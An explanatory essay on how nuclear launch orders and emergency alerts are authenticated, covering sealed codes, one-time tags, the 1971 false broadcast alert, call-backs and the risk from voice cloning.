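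The command center's copy of the code probably matters most. In Waller's account, that copy is also on a sealed card, so a person has to break a seal before anyone can write a valid order. Lewis's argument therefore applies to the command center as well as the crews. It would not apply if the command center also kept the codes in a database, perhaps to save time or to supply its backups. A program with access to the database could add a valid code to a message without anyone opening a card, and every crew would find a match. Lewis quoted Waller's description in 2010, and none of the more recent accounts says whether command centers still keep their codes only on sealed cards.

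## How hard is a sealed code to forge?

Someone who has never seen a sealed code can only guess it, and the odds depend on the code's length and on how many guesses the recipient allows. Two random letters give 26 × 26 = 676 possibilities. Six random characters drawn from the 26 letters and ten digits give about 2.2 billion. These lengths are illustrations, because the public record doesn't reliably give the length of the codes on the president's or the crews' cards. In *The Practice of Authentication* (1986), Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the general rule that a code of r random bits leaves a forger one chance in 2ʳ. The six-character code above has about 31 bits.

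A short code can be enough when a person checks it and allows only one try. A single guess at two letters succeeds about 0.15 percent of the time, and an officer who hears a wrong answer is unlikely to allow another guess. A computer that accepted unlimited attempts would let a forger try all 676 combinations almost at once. If the code had six characters, each a letter or digit, a forger making one guess every second for a year would cover only 1.4 percent of the possibilities.

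Some encrypted phone calls rely on the same principle. Under the *ZRTP* standard (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011), the two callers read a short string aloud to check that nobody is intercepting and relaying their call. The protocol makes an intruder commit to a choice before the string is known, so the intruder gets only one guess. With a string of only 16 bits, that guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding.

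Launch crews are somewhat less able to detect a forgery because they receive a coded message and can't listen for hesitation in a voice. Public accounts of their procedures don't include the number of bad messages a crew would reject before someone raised an alarm.

### Code words and computed tags

A forger who intercepts a genuine order may not need to guess its code word. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, distinguishes impersonation, in which an opponent invents a message before any genuine one exists, from substitution, in which the opponent intercepts a genuine message and replaces it. A long code word protects well against impersonation, but on its own it doesn't protect against substitution, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the message. If someone changed the plan number in an order and left the code word alone, the recipient would still find a match.

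Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, uses a toy example to show how seeing one genuine order can make it easy to forge another. A commander sends a three-digit number. Even numbers mean "Attack Russia", odd numbers mean "Attack China", and a genuine number always leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who doesn't know the secret remainder has about a 1 in 337 chance of inventing an acceptable order. But an enemy who sees the genuine order 12, and knows what it means, can add 337 to get 349, which has the right remainder but means "Attack China".

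The US military traditionally used encryption to prevent forgery. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Simmons describes a common military procedure in which the sender adds the code from a sealed card to the end of the message and encrypts the whole thing. The encryption has to mix the code thoroughly into the rest so that an outsider can't separate the two and reuse the code with a different text. The procedure therefore works only if the whole message stays secret. DeCosta, however, remembers unencrypted broadcasts. If he is right and the codes were bare code words, their protection against substitution depended on outsiders being unable to tell what the letter groups meant.

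A tag computed from the text avoids this dependence on secrecy. The sender combines the message with a secret to produce a short string, and the recipient repeats the calculation to check it. An altered message would need a different tag. Simmons cites the Federal Reserve's electronic transfers in the 1980s, where every bit of the text affected a 64-bit tag and the text itself could be sent unencrypted. Sandia had needed something similar in the early 1970s for seismic sensors that would monitor a proposed nuclear test ban. The Soviets wanted to read the data leaving their territory, and the Americans wanted to be sure nobody had altered it.

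### A one-time tag worked by hand

The simplest secure tag needs only multiplication and addition:

tag = a × m + b (mod 101)

The message, m, is written as a number from 0 to 100, and "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The two ends share the secret numbers a and b, which they chose at random beforehand. *Introduction to Cryptology* (Pintore, 2020) gives the general version, which works with any prime number in place of 101.

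Suppose a = 17 and b = 5, and messages 3 and 4 stand for two different strike plans. Message 3 gets the tag 17 × 3 + 5 = 56. Message 4 gets 17 × 4 + 5 = 73.

Suppose a forger knows the formula, sees message 3 with its tag of 56, and wants to send message 4 instead. The forger now knows that 3a + b leaves a remainder of 56, but many secrets fit, because each possible a has exactly one b that works.

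| Possible a | Matching b | Tag for message 3 | Tag for message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 53 | 56 | 57 |
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 58 |
| 17 | 5 | 56 | 73 |
| 100 | 59 | 56 | 55 |

The full table would have 101 rows, and each number from 0 to 100 would appear exactly once in the last column. All the rows are equally likely, so the forger has a 1 in 101 chance of producing the right tag for message 4, the same as before seeing anything. A faster computer doesn't help, because the intercepted message doesn't contain the missing information.

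Using the same secret twice destroys the protection. A forger who has seen both tags can subtract 56 from 73 to get a = 17, and then b = 5 follows. The forger can now compute a valid tag for any message, such as 90 for message 5. Adding more secret material allows more messages. According to Pintore, holding a forger to one chance in 2ⁿ takes at least 2n bits of secret for one message and n more bits for each further one. The system therefore uses up secrets as it sends messages, much as launch crews use up sealed cards.

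A chance of 1 in 101 would be far too high for a real order, but using larger numbers lowers it. *Randomness in Cryptography* (Dodis and Miles, 2013) describes a version that cuts a long message into blocks and still needs only two secret numbers. A 150-character message, the reported length of an EAM, would make 25 blocks of six characters. With a tag of about six characters, a forger's chance of success would be at most 25 in 2.2 billion, or roughly 1 in 87 million. The secret would be about 12 characters long, which would easily fit on a card.

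A tag protects more of the message than a bare code word does, but it is harder for people to check. Nobody could do the calculation by eye in the minute or two available, so the crew would have to type the secret into a machine. That would give up some of the benefit Lewis saw in having people compare codes on paper.

### Repeats and delays

The security proof doesn't cover replay, because its formal definition counts a forgery as successful only if the recipient accepts a new message. If an attacker resent message 3 with its genuine tag of 56, the recipient would accept it unless the sender and recipient had agreed to retire the secret after one use. With sealed cards, the rule against accepting a code from an already opened card prevents replay.

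That rule doesn't protect against delayed messages, which Simmons says authentication should detect. A genuine order that first reached a crew hours late would still match an unopened card. The text therefore has to show when the order applies. The launch time in an EAM may do this, provided that nobody can change it without the crew noticing.

### Security without a hard problem

Dodis and Miles prove their result for a "computationally unbounded" adversary, meaning one with unlimited computing power. Most cryptography in everyday use gives a weaker guarantee, because it relies on the forger being unable to finish a calculation in a reasonable time.

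Simmons illustrates the difference with DES, an encryption standard of the period that had 2⁵⁶ possible keys. His sender encrypts the result of a coin toss together with 63 fixed bits, and a blind guess succeeds about once in 2⁶³ attempts, compared with once in 101 in the toy scheme. But once a forger sees one genuine message, there is a 99.6 percent chance that only one key fits it. A forger with enough computing power could find that key and then forge the opposite result with certainty. In the toy scheme, 101 candidates would remain however long the forger worked.

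The traditional military procedure combines both kinds of security. No amount of computing can reveal a random code that has never left its card, but the protection against someone moving that code to another message is only as strong as the encryption.

Digital signatures depend more directly on hard problems. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Simmons points out that when both ends share a secret instead, each can do anything the other can, so a recipient could write a false order and authenticate it. He thought the military could accept this risk, partly because an officer who produces an unopened card has good evidence of not knowing the code inside. Signatures remove the risk because the key that checks them can't create them. But this holds only while nobody can work out the private key from the public one, which people believe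 is a hard mathematical problem.

HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, shows how such a belief can change. Its security relied on how hard it is to recognize when two grids of points in a high-dimensional space are the same grid seen from different angles. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review when the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack used a symmetry the model had found in HAWK's grid, which nobody had exploited before.

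Anthropic says the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, meaning the keys would have to be twice as large to restore the original security. Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that recovering a key for one proposed version takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations instead of 2¹⁵⁰. That is about four trillion times fewer, but still far more than any computer can perform. They recovered a key for a smaller test version in a few hours on one server.

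No working system used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it. One of them, Leo Ducas, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the attack exposed a weakness in this design and not in the underlying mathematics. Daan van Gent, who had worked on earlier attacks, thought those attacks had been only one modest step short. These comments are a fair defense of the research field, but they don't do much to reassure anyone who has to rely on a signature. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) argues that too few people have studied the handful of problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography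 that already protects the internet, though not in the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

A one-time tag can't fail in this way, because its security doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. It can still fail if it is used carelessly. The proof assumes that the secret is truly random, and Dodis and Miles show that each missing bit of randomness can double the forger's chance. If the equipment that generates the codes produced a hidden pattern, the forger's chance could be much higher than the length of the code suggests.

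### Which method do launch orders use?

Public sources don't show whether EAMs use bare code words, computed tags or a combination. Anderson writes that nuclear command and control drove the development of one-time codes, but he worked only from public sources and doesn't say that today's launch orders use them. The procedure Simmons described in the 1980s, with matched cards from the NSA, closely resembles Waller's account of the submarine cards, but Simmons doesn't mention EAMs, and the military may have changed its methods since.

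The codes that unlock weapons may also be secured differently from the authenticators. According to Anderson, US systems now use public-key cryptography for the unlock codes, so that a technician who learns one bomb's code during maintenance can't work out the code for all of them. A mathematical discovery could therefore weaken the locks on the weapons without making an authenticator any easier to guess.

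Every figure given here, from 1 in 676 to 1 in 87 million, assumes that the forger can't read the secret. Simmons assumes that the opponent knows the whole system and can watch every message, but doesn't know which secret the two ends have chosen. Someone who knows that a is 17 and b is 5 will produce the right tag for message 4 on the first try, and making the numbers larger wouldn't help. Simmons explains that the military generally kept sealed authenticators under two-person control until they were used because anyone with access to one could authenticate a false message.

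## What happens when a genuine code is attached to a mistaken message?

The message passes the check because the code is real, so the recipient has to notice the mistake some other way. This happened on February 20, 1971, when a warning center accidentally sent a presidential emergency alert with that day's correct code word to radio and television stations across the United States. The alert was a public warning, not a launch order, and used none of the codes described so far. But the stations checked it much as a launch crew would, by comparing the code in the message with one from a sealed envelope.

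### The wrong tape

The Emergency Broadcast System was meant to let the president speak to the whole country at short notice, above all in a nuclear attack. The National Warning Center, a civil defense office at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, could take over the teletype lines that carried news from the Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI) to stations. On Saturday mornings it sent a test by feeding punched paper tape into a machine. *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near* (Blakemore, 2017) reports that one Saturday that year an operator named W. S. Eberhardt put in the tape for a real alert instead.

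Flawn Williams was working at Channel 44, a small all-news television station in Chicago. He remembers the AP machine ringing ten bells and printing the word "hatefulness" twice, followed by an emergency notification "directed by the President" and an order to stop normal broadcasting immediately. He took it for the weekly test until he saw the code word, then opened a sealed red envelope that listed two words for each day, one to start an alert and one to end it. The words for February 20 were "hatefulness" and "impish".

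Nobody on the shift had learned what to do in a real alert. The message told them to broadcast "Message One", but the emergency folder contained only Message Two, a more serious warning. They also had no way to open a live microphone, so they played part of their usual sign-off and shut down the transmitter without telling viewers why.

The center's attempts to cancel the alert made things worse. Williams gives these times, which are one hour behind Eastern time:

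| Chicago time | Message | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| 8:33 | The alert | "Hatefulness", correct |
| 8:50 | AP bulletin blaming a wrong tape, then a cancellation from the center | None |
| 8:59 | Another cancellation from the center | "Hatefulness", the word for starting an alert |
| 9:13 | Another cancellation from the center | "Impish", correct |

Channel 44's staff believed the 8:50 messages and went back on the air before noticing that "impish" was missing. When the next cancellation arrived with the wrong word, they began to suspect that an enemy had taken over the news wires. Blakemore reports that the center's employees couldn't find the word they needed and failed six times to cancel the alert. Williams describes fewer failures, perhaps because some attempts never reached Chicago or because Blakemore's count includes AP bulletins.

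### How stations responded

Williams says, without giving a source, that fewer than half of the country's stations checked whether the message was authentic and fewer than 10 percent went off the air. The 10 percent figure doesn't show exactly how many stations obeyed, because the alert allowed some to keep broadcasting. Still, most stations seem to have assumed that the message was a mistake or not to have seen it until the episode was over. The AP's own Chicago bureau didn't notice the message until Channel 44 called.

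Some stations did obey. Carlson's *The Emergency Broadcast Alert of 1971 That Wasn't* reports that WOWO in Fort Wayne, Indiana, interrupted its programs, and its announcer begged listeners not to call because the staff were also trying to find out what was wrong. WGN, which was supposed to alert the rest of Chicago, started a recorded announcement of an emergency. About halfway through, a live announcer broke in to apologize and said that it had run by mistake. *Variety*, which Blakemore quotes, reported that some stations "went off the air without having the nerve to broadcast the warning". Other stations checked first. The WTIC Alumni Site records that WTIC verified that the alert was an error and did not switch to emergency programming, but it doesn't explain how the station verified this.

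KLPM in Minot, North Dakota, 15 miles from an Air Force base that was a likely target, acted on the alert. Hoffbeck writes in *False Nuclear Alert Message* that its listeners waited 18 minutes for relief, until the message with the code word "impish" arrived. But by Williams's times, that message took 40 minutes. Eighteen minutes fits the first cancellation, so KLPM may have accepted a message with no code word, as Channel 44 did.

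The stations that ignored the alert were right, but they would have behaved the same way in a real attack. A station employee remarked to UPI that hydrogen bombs might really have been falling at the time. The public warning system did fairly badly on both halves of the always/never requirement that morning, because it issued a false alert and most of the stations that received it failed to act on it.

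President Nixon ordered an investigation, according to Hoffbeck, who drew on newspapers from the time. Investigators told the center to stop keeping the real tape next to the test tape and to put it in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. None of these accounts cites an official report of the inquiry. The military later acknowledged in a briefing script that the center had released a real activation message instead of a test, but the script doesn't describe the inquiry. The script appears in Aerospace Defense Command's *ADCOM EBS Procedures*, a 1976 manual for the command that had by then taken over the center's role.

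### What the code word proved

"Hatefulness" proved that the sender had access to that day's code word, which the warning center was supposed to have. The alert met three of the five conditions a recipient would want to check in an order: it came from the right office, nobody had altered it on the way, and the word was valid only that day. It failed the other two, meaning and facts, because the president hadn't decided anything and there was no attack. A computed tag would not have helped, since the center's equipment would have produced a valid tag for the wrong text.

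The stations therefore had to judge how likely a mistake was. Suppose that errors at the center caused a false alert once every ten years and that a real attack would come once every 500 years. A correctly coded alert would then be false about 98 percent of the time, before anyone considered other evidence. A longer or better guarded code word wouldn't change those odds, because the errors come from people entitled to use it.

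The other evidence was hard to interpret. The alert arrived at about the time of the weekly test, which suggested a mistake, but Williams also thought an enemy might choose that moment because everyone would assume a mistake. His engineer found every other television station in Chicago showing its normal programs, which could mean that the stations had found the alert to be false or that they hadn't seen it. Launch crews have even less evidence. They can't turn on a television to see whether other crews have received the same order, and a real order might well arrive during a crisis that made it believable.

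### Cancelling a false alert

A cancellation must be authenticated separately, because otherwise an attacker could cancel a genuine warning with one short message. An instruction to stop a nuclear launch before the missiles leave needs the same protection. If that instruction were easier to fake than the launch order, an adversary could use it to block a retaliation the president had ordered.

The center's 8:59 message did not prove that the center had sent it, because it repeated "hatefulness", which by then had gone out to stations all over the country (5,000 radio and 800 television stations, according to the Daily Kos post *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack*). Anyone who had read the alert could have sent the same message. "Impish" was still secret outside the center and the stations' envelopes, so a message containing it would have been some evidence that it came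 from the center.

But insisting on the right word could delay a correction. The AP bulletin at 8:50 correctly explained what had happened, yet a station that followed the rules strictly would have disregarded it for another 23 minutes. The cancellation word is only useful if the people who make the mistake can find it quickly. Retractions can be slow for other reasons, too. In January 2020, Canadian officials took about 90 minutes to withdraw a false alert about an Ontario nuclear power plant, according to Williams.

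### The redesigned system

A revised broadcast system began operating on November 2, 1972. According to Aerospace Defense Command, the system's designers wanted additional controls at every stage of sending an alert to prevent a repeat of the 1971 error. The command, in Colorado, and an Army communications agency in Virginia became the two posts that could send an alert. Manuals from both survive in the papers of President Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen.

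To start an alert, a White House communications officer traveling with the president would telephone one of the posts. The officer and the post staff exchanged pairs of letters from a confidential list, which had separate sets for real alerts and tests. Two people at the post then unlocked a cabinet that neither could open alone. It had separate compartments for real and test tapes. The tapes were red for a real alert and yellow for the weekly test. The Army agency, however, kept the weekly test tape outside the cabinet. The tape stopped automatically before the text of the alert so that both people could check that they had the right tape.

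In 1971 the operator seems only to have fed in a tape that already included the code word "hatefulness", although none of the accounts explains how the word got there. Under the new procedure, the tape stopped wherever a code word belonged, and the operator typed it in from a list inside a sealed red envelope. Words for tests were printed on the outside. The U.S. Army Interagency Communications Agency's *Emergency Broadcast System Procedures* (1975) also required staff to remove the real list from the envelope they kept with the test tapes, so someone who meant to run a test would not have a real code word to hand. Carlson writes that officials did away with the code words after 1971, but these manuals show that they kept them.

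The designers also tried to catch drafting errors. Each alert included a number that the telephone company used to determine how to connect the stations. The operator had to write this number in words, because a slip in "thirty-two" would probably produce an obvious misspelling, while a slip in "32" could produce a different valid number. A second person checked each entry before the tape restarted.

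Sealed cards may give launch orders similar protection. If command centers still keep their codes only on those cards, nobody could send a valid order just by picking up the wrong prepared message. The military also sends exercise EAMs, and the public accounts of launch procedures don't explain how it keeps exercise codes separate from real ones.

### The telephone check

A teletype network linked the two posts to about 25 terminals at broadcasters, news agencies and telephone company offices. A separate telephone network connected the posts with AP in New York and UPI in Chicago. While the alert was still going out by teletype, an officer at the sending post called both agencies to confirm it. In the script in U.S. Army Interagency Communications Agency's *Emergency Broadcast System Procedures (Supplement)* (1975), the officer states that the president has ordered an activation, reads out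 the code word and asks whether the agency is receiving the message.

This was out-of-band authentication in the broad sense, but not a call-back, because the sender placed the call. It would have exposed an intruder who controlled only the teletype line. It protected less against a fault at the sending post, because that post used both networks and gave the same code word on each.

Even so, the call would probably have caught the 1971 mistake within minutes. The posts also confirmed weekly tests by telephone, so an operator who believed he was sending a test would have told AP so while its machine was printing a real alert, and the contradiction would have been obvious. The call was a check on meaning because a person had to say what the message was supposed to be. But it went only to the two news agencies, and individual stations still relied on the envelope.

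Officials may have added the telephone check because of the 1971 error, but the manuals don't establish this. Aerospace Defense Command's briefing connects that error with the new controls in general and with the safeguards built into the tapes. Its summary of safeguards lists authentication, the locked cabinet, the automatic stops and a check that stations had received the message, but not the telephone network. The network appears instead in the description of the communications equipment, as a means of confirmation and a backup for sending alerts.

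The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *EBS Activation and Termination Procedures*, a set of instructions from the Federal Communications Commission, describes how the posts could send the alert by ordinary telephone if either network failed. To authenticate the call, they used a second, white envelope. The caller gave a name, a telephone number and a challenge word from that envelope, and the person who answered gave the matching reply word. This exchange showed each person that the other held the same list. The caller then read out the alert, which still had to include the day's word from the red envelope to authenticate the message itself.

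### When the sender believes the message

In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a text alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile and added, "This is not a drill." Williams says that the employee, who had ten years' experience, had apparently heard an audio message containing the same phrase during a shift change. He missed the word "Exercise" at the beginning and end of the message.

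On this account, the Hawaii employee chose the message he meant to send, whereas in 1971 Eberhardt meant to send a test and chose the wrong tape. Asking Eberhardt what he was sending would have revealed the error. If a colleague had asked the Hawaii employee whether the alert was real, he would presumably have said yes. Only someone with separate information about whether a missile was coming could have corrected him.

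Messages can also contradict themselves. In another case from 2018, the National Weather Service sent a routine test message that was clearly labeled as a test in its text but coded as a real tsunami warning in the accompanying data. According to Williams, the weather company AccuWeather passed it on to customers in Florida and the Caribbean as real. Anyone who read the text before forwarding it could have seen that it was a test.

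In an earlier accident, in Illinois in June 2007, a federal agency installing a new satellite warning system sent out a test it had meant to keep internal. The test was sent as an emergency action notification, the same kind of top-priority alert as in 1971. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes dead air and then, on almost every Chicago station, the voice of a WGN radio host trying to work out what was happening. Most stations in 1971 had carried on with their Saturday programs, but nearly all the Chicago stations relayed the 2007 alert, which suggests that nobody there had a chance to doubt it first.

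## When can a recipient call back or ask for confirmation?

A recipient can ask for confirmation only if there is time and someone to answer. Command center staff have both when the president calls them unprompted. A missile crew has a minute or two, and a submerged submarine mostly receives messages rather than sending them.

The most useful confirmation is a call-back, like a bank clerk's call to a customer's number on file. The recipient chooses the channel and knows whom to contact before the message arrives. The person who answers should also give a secret that wasn't in the order, because hearing the order's code again proves very little if an intruder has already stolen it.

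Even a good call-back needs a rule for when nobody answers. If the recipient must wait, an enemy can prevent retaliation by destroying the command center. If the recipient may carry out the order anyway, the call-back gives no protection against a false order whenever the line is down.

### Questioning the president

General Kehler told senators in 2017 that he would have responded to an order he doubted by saying "I have a question about this" and "I'm not ready to proceed", according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky* (2017). He admitted that he didn't know what would happen next, because nobody had ever been in that situation. The Durango Herald reported that he agreed STRATCOM could refuse an order that failed the legal tests, but expected a "very difficult conversation", after which the president might put a new general in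 charge.

He told Knight-Boyle that the officer who takes the call should begin by saying "we need more information" rather than no. His own first test would have been whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. He thought officers could in theory simply reply, "You got it, boss," but found that implausible.

A recipient's questions mainly test the meaning of an order and the facts behind it. They may also help confirm the sender's identity, since an impostor who had the right code would still have to explain why a nuclear strike was needed.

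They have to come early, though. According to Blair, the Pentagon normally sends the order straight to the crews, and STRATCOM's commander receives it at the same time. A commander who wasn't on the call with the president could only try to send a termination order, which would almost certainly arrive too late. Termination orders have their own codes, or did during the Cold War, when crews kept them in the same safes as the launch codes, according to *Mad Fiction*, Blair's 2014 review of a book about nuclear accidents.

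The officer best placed to ask questions may also be fairly junior. A one-star general or admiral heads the Pentagon war room, but Blair notes that the senior person on duty is normally a colonel, whereas Kehler was imagining the conversation from the position of a four-star general.

### Schlesinger's instruction

In 1974, as the Watergate scandal brought down President Nixon, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly tried to add a call-back by telling the military to check unusual White House orders with him before acting.

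Accounts differ on what Schlesinger said. The Australian website Pearls and Irritations quotes a Washington Post report from August 22, 1974, two weeks after Nixon announced his resignation. According to that report, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had "kept a close watch" for orders outside the normal chain of command. Blair writes that Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly asked the Pentagon to check any strange orders with them. In Knight-Boyle's version, the instruction was specifically about nuclear launch orders.

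Schlesinger's own account was narrower. The official Pentagon history, *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, says he later recalled saying that any White House order that came "other than through me" was to go to him and "not to be acted upon". He did not mention Kissinger or nuclear weapons in that recollection. The history also says that Schlesinger himself was the source of the newspaper stories, which he had told to reporters at a lunch. Ford was furious and thought the suggestion that commanders might act illegally was a stab in the back for the armed forces.

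History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story is false and reports finding no documents or officials to support it. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did send commanders a message on August 8 advising more vigilance. Two more messages went out under Schlesinger's name the next day, but they only passed on the new president's greetings and promised him the department's loyalty. Admiral Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor, called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous" because no officer could act outside the chain of command. But another chapter of the Department of Defense history states as fact that Schlesinger made sure Nixon gave the military no improper orders.

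The missing paperwork proves little, because a discreet secretary would have given such an instruction orally. But the story seems to depend on Schlesinger's own account. He probably said something of the kind to the Joint Chiefs. It is unknown whether the duty officers at the NMCC, who would have received a nuclear order first, ever heard it.

General Milley apparently had this precedent in mind in the last days of President Trump's first term. According to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described by The Japan Times (2021), he told senior officers to "do the process" of consulting him if they received an order to attack. He had each of them agree aloud, and he knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger".

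Both arrangements had some features of a good call-back. The officers knew in advance whom to contact and could presumably choose how. But no account mentions a separate code, and neither man had the authority to approve or veto a launch. Knight-Boyle doubts that officers would have been obliged to follow either instruction. Blair thought Schlesinger's instruction may have been prudent, but called it an unreliable stopgap that set a bad precedent.

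### How long each recipient has

Once the command center has sent an order, the time left for doubts depends mostly on the weapon. These are the times that Knight-Boyle and Blair report:

| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Command center sends the order | About one minute, or "a couple of minutes" |
| Land-based missiles launch after the order arrives | As little as two minutes |
| Submarines are ready to launch | About 15 minutes |
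| Loaded bombers fly from US bases to near the target country's border | About eight hours |

The launch timeline for land-based missiles leaves almost no time for a call-back. Blair says Minuteman crews could finish their checklist in just over a minute, and that up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

The submarine figure is less certain. In 2014 Blair put it at 12 minutes, which he says is how long the missiles' gyroscopes take to spin up. That time may reflect the machinery more than any checking by the crew, although a crew could check a message while the gyroscopes were starting. Bomber crews have by far the most time to hear a correction, and even more in peacetime, when the bombers aren't loaded and loading takes 12 to 24 hours.

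### Major Hering's question

Public accounts of the Minuteman procedure don't include a call to anyone outside the launch center to confirm the order, but one crew can sometimes veto another's vote to launch. Blair writes that a vote from a single crew starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, and that the squadron's missiles launch when it runs out unless another surviving crew vetoes the launch. With votes from two crews, there is no such wait. The veto could stop one crew acting alone but, like the voting itself, would be little help against a false order with a valid code.

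Harold Hering, an Air Force major whose career ended over this subject, began training as a launch officer in 1973. He told Radiolab (2017) that his instructors said each launch officer controlled more firepower than all the generals in history. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that after one class he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch "on a whim".

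Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) adds that he wanted to know whether the order was "lawful". The exact wording is hard to recover after four decades, but Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he and Radiolab's reporter did their best to establish it.

The Air Force answered that launch officers had no need to know. It removed Hering from training, and in 1975 a board of inquiry recommended his discharge.

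A call-back would not have answered his question. An officer at the command center could have confirmed that the president had given the order, but not that the president was sane, and a crew had no time to hear the legal argument. The Air Force had a reason to put the safeguard higher up the chain, though that reason didn't justify dismissing him for asking where the safeguard was. If every crew insisted on judging the president's decision for itself, an adversary might doubt that the missiles would ever launch, which would weaken the "always" half of the requirement.

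### The disputed order on Okinawa

*The Okinawa Missiles of October*, a 2015 article by Aaron Tovish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, tells the story of a missile crew that did call back. It is based mainly on the memories of John Bordne, a former Air Force missile technician. Bordne said that on October 28, 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, crews on Okinawa received an order to launch nuclear cruise missiles, and that the codes matched.

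Bordne says that Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at the site, was suspicious because US forces were not at the highest state of alert, as they should have been before a launch, and because most of his crew's targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett telephoned the missile operations center and asked for the message again, and the center repeated the order. He called a second time and insisted that the center either raise the alert or cancel the launch. The center then told the crews to stand down.

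Several other veterans of the squadron told the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* later in 2015 that no such order had come and that the events Bordne described could not have happened. Bassett had died by then, and no public document confirms the order. On the present evidence, it may never have existed. Men on other shifts might not have known about it, and the military would have had every reason to keep it secret, but so serious an error should have left some trace in the records or in more people's memories.

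If Bordne is right, the first call didn't help, because the center that had made the mistake repeated it. Bassett's knowledge of the alert level gave him something specific to challenge.

### Unexpected orders at sea

Submarine crews find it harder to ask questions because they rely on staying hidden, and they can receive messages more easily than they can reply. An older system used extremely low frequency radio, which penetrates deep water but is so slow that it could send only three-letter groups, according to a passage from Waller's *Big Red* quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). One use of these groups was to tell a submarine to come nearer the surface for a longer message.

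Blair published three accounts of a rule that requires submarine crews to seek confirmation of some orders. In the first, he wrote that a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found a security weakness in the naval communications used for launch orders. In response, the Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an order that arrived "out of the blue".

Blair repeated the claim three years later in a New York Times opinion article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017). He wrote that crews would never accept an unexpected order unless they could verify it "through a second source", and that he had learned of the weakness by interviewing military officials. In 2018 he wrote more specifically that the submarines would surface to confirm an order that came without an earlier rise in alert.

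The three versions are compatible, but they all come from Blair, and none cites a public document that sets out the rule. Blair had been a launch officer and had good sources, so it is reasonable to believe that the Navy tightened its procedures. The details are less certain and may have changed since.

If Blair is right, the Navy didn't want to rely on the authenticator alone, even though an intruder in the communications system would still have needed it.

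How much the extra check adds depends on the second source. A second radio channel from the same command center would expose an intruder who controlled only the first channel, but not a mistake by the center's own staff, so contact with a different post would be better. Surfacing would at least let the submarine's crew ask a question, but it could give away their position.

The Navy could use different rules in different situations. Once commanders had raised the alert, an order would no longer be unexpected, and the crew could presumably act on it without the extra step. This protects the ability to retaliate in a crisis, but it makes the check depend on situation reporting. If a false warning had led commanders to raise the alert, a mistaken order would probably get less scrutiny.

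According to Blair, the military did not extend the rule to Minuteman crews, because an attack might destroy their missiles while they waited for confirmation. Submarines at sea can wait because they are hard to find. Minuteman crews therefore appear to have no special procedure for an unexpected order, even though they have the least time to notice a false one.

### What a familiar voice is worth

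People who confirm something by telephone often rely partly on recognizing the other person's voice, and the president may have to as well. Knight-Boyle reports that, according to some insiders, the first word of an attack could come as a direct call to the president's cell phone, although Kehler and Weaver both described a formal process over a secure channel. The authentication card proves the president's identity to the officer, but public accounts describe no similar test of the officer's identity.

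Software can now copy a voice from a short recording. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played listeners a real voice and its clone, and the listeners judged the two to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, listeners correctly identified the artificial ones only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Nadine Lavan and colleagues found similar results in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (2025), where listeners judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human.

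These results allow a rough comparison between a voice and a code. Suppose an officer always recognized the genuine president but also accepted a clone 80 percent of the time. Recognizing the voice would multiply the odds that the caller was genuine by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A correct two-letter code, which a guesser would get right once in 676 tries, would multiply the odds by 676. Adding people to the call wouldn't help much, because they would all hear the same voice.

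The comparison may be unfair to officers who know the president well. The listeners in these experiments heard short recordings and mostly didn't know the speakers, whereas a close adviser might notice an odd phrase or a wrong reaction. On the other hand, cloning software has had more than a year to improve since the experiments.

Impostors have already used cloned voices to pose as senior officials. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April, often to other officials and their contacts. That July, the *Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. US officials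 said the attempts were unsophisticated and had failed.

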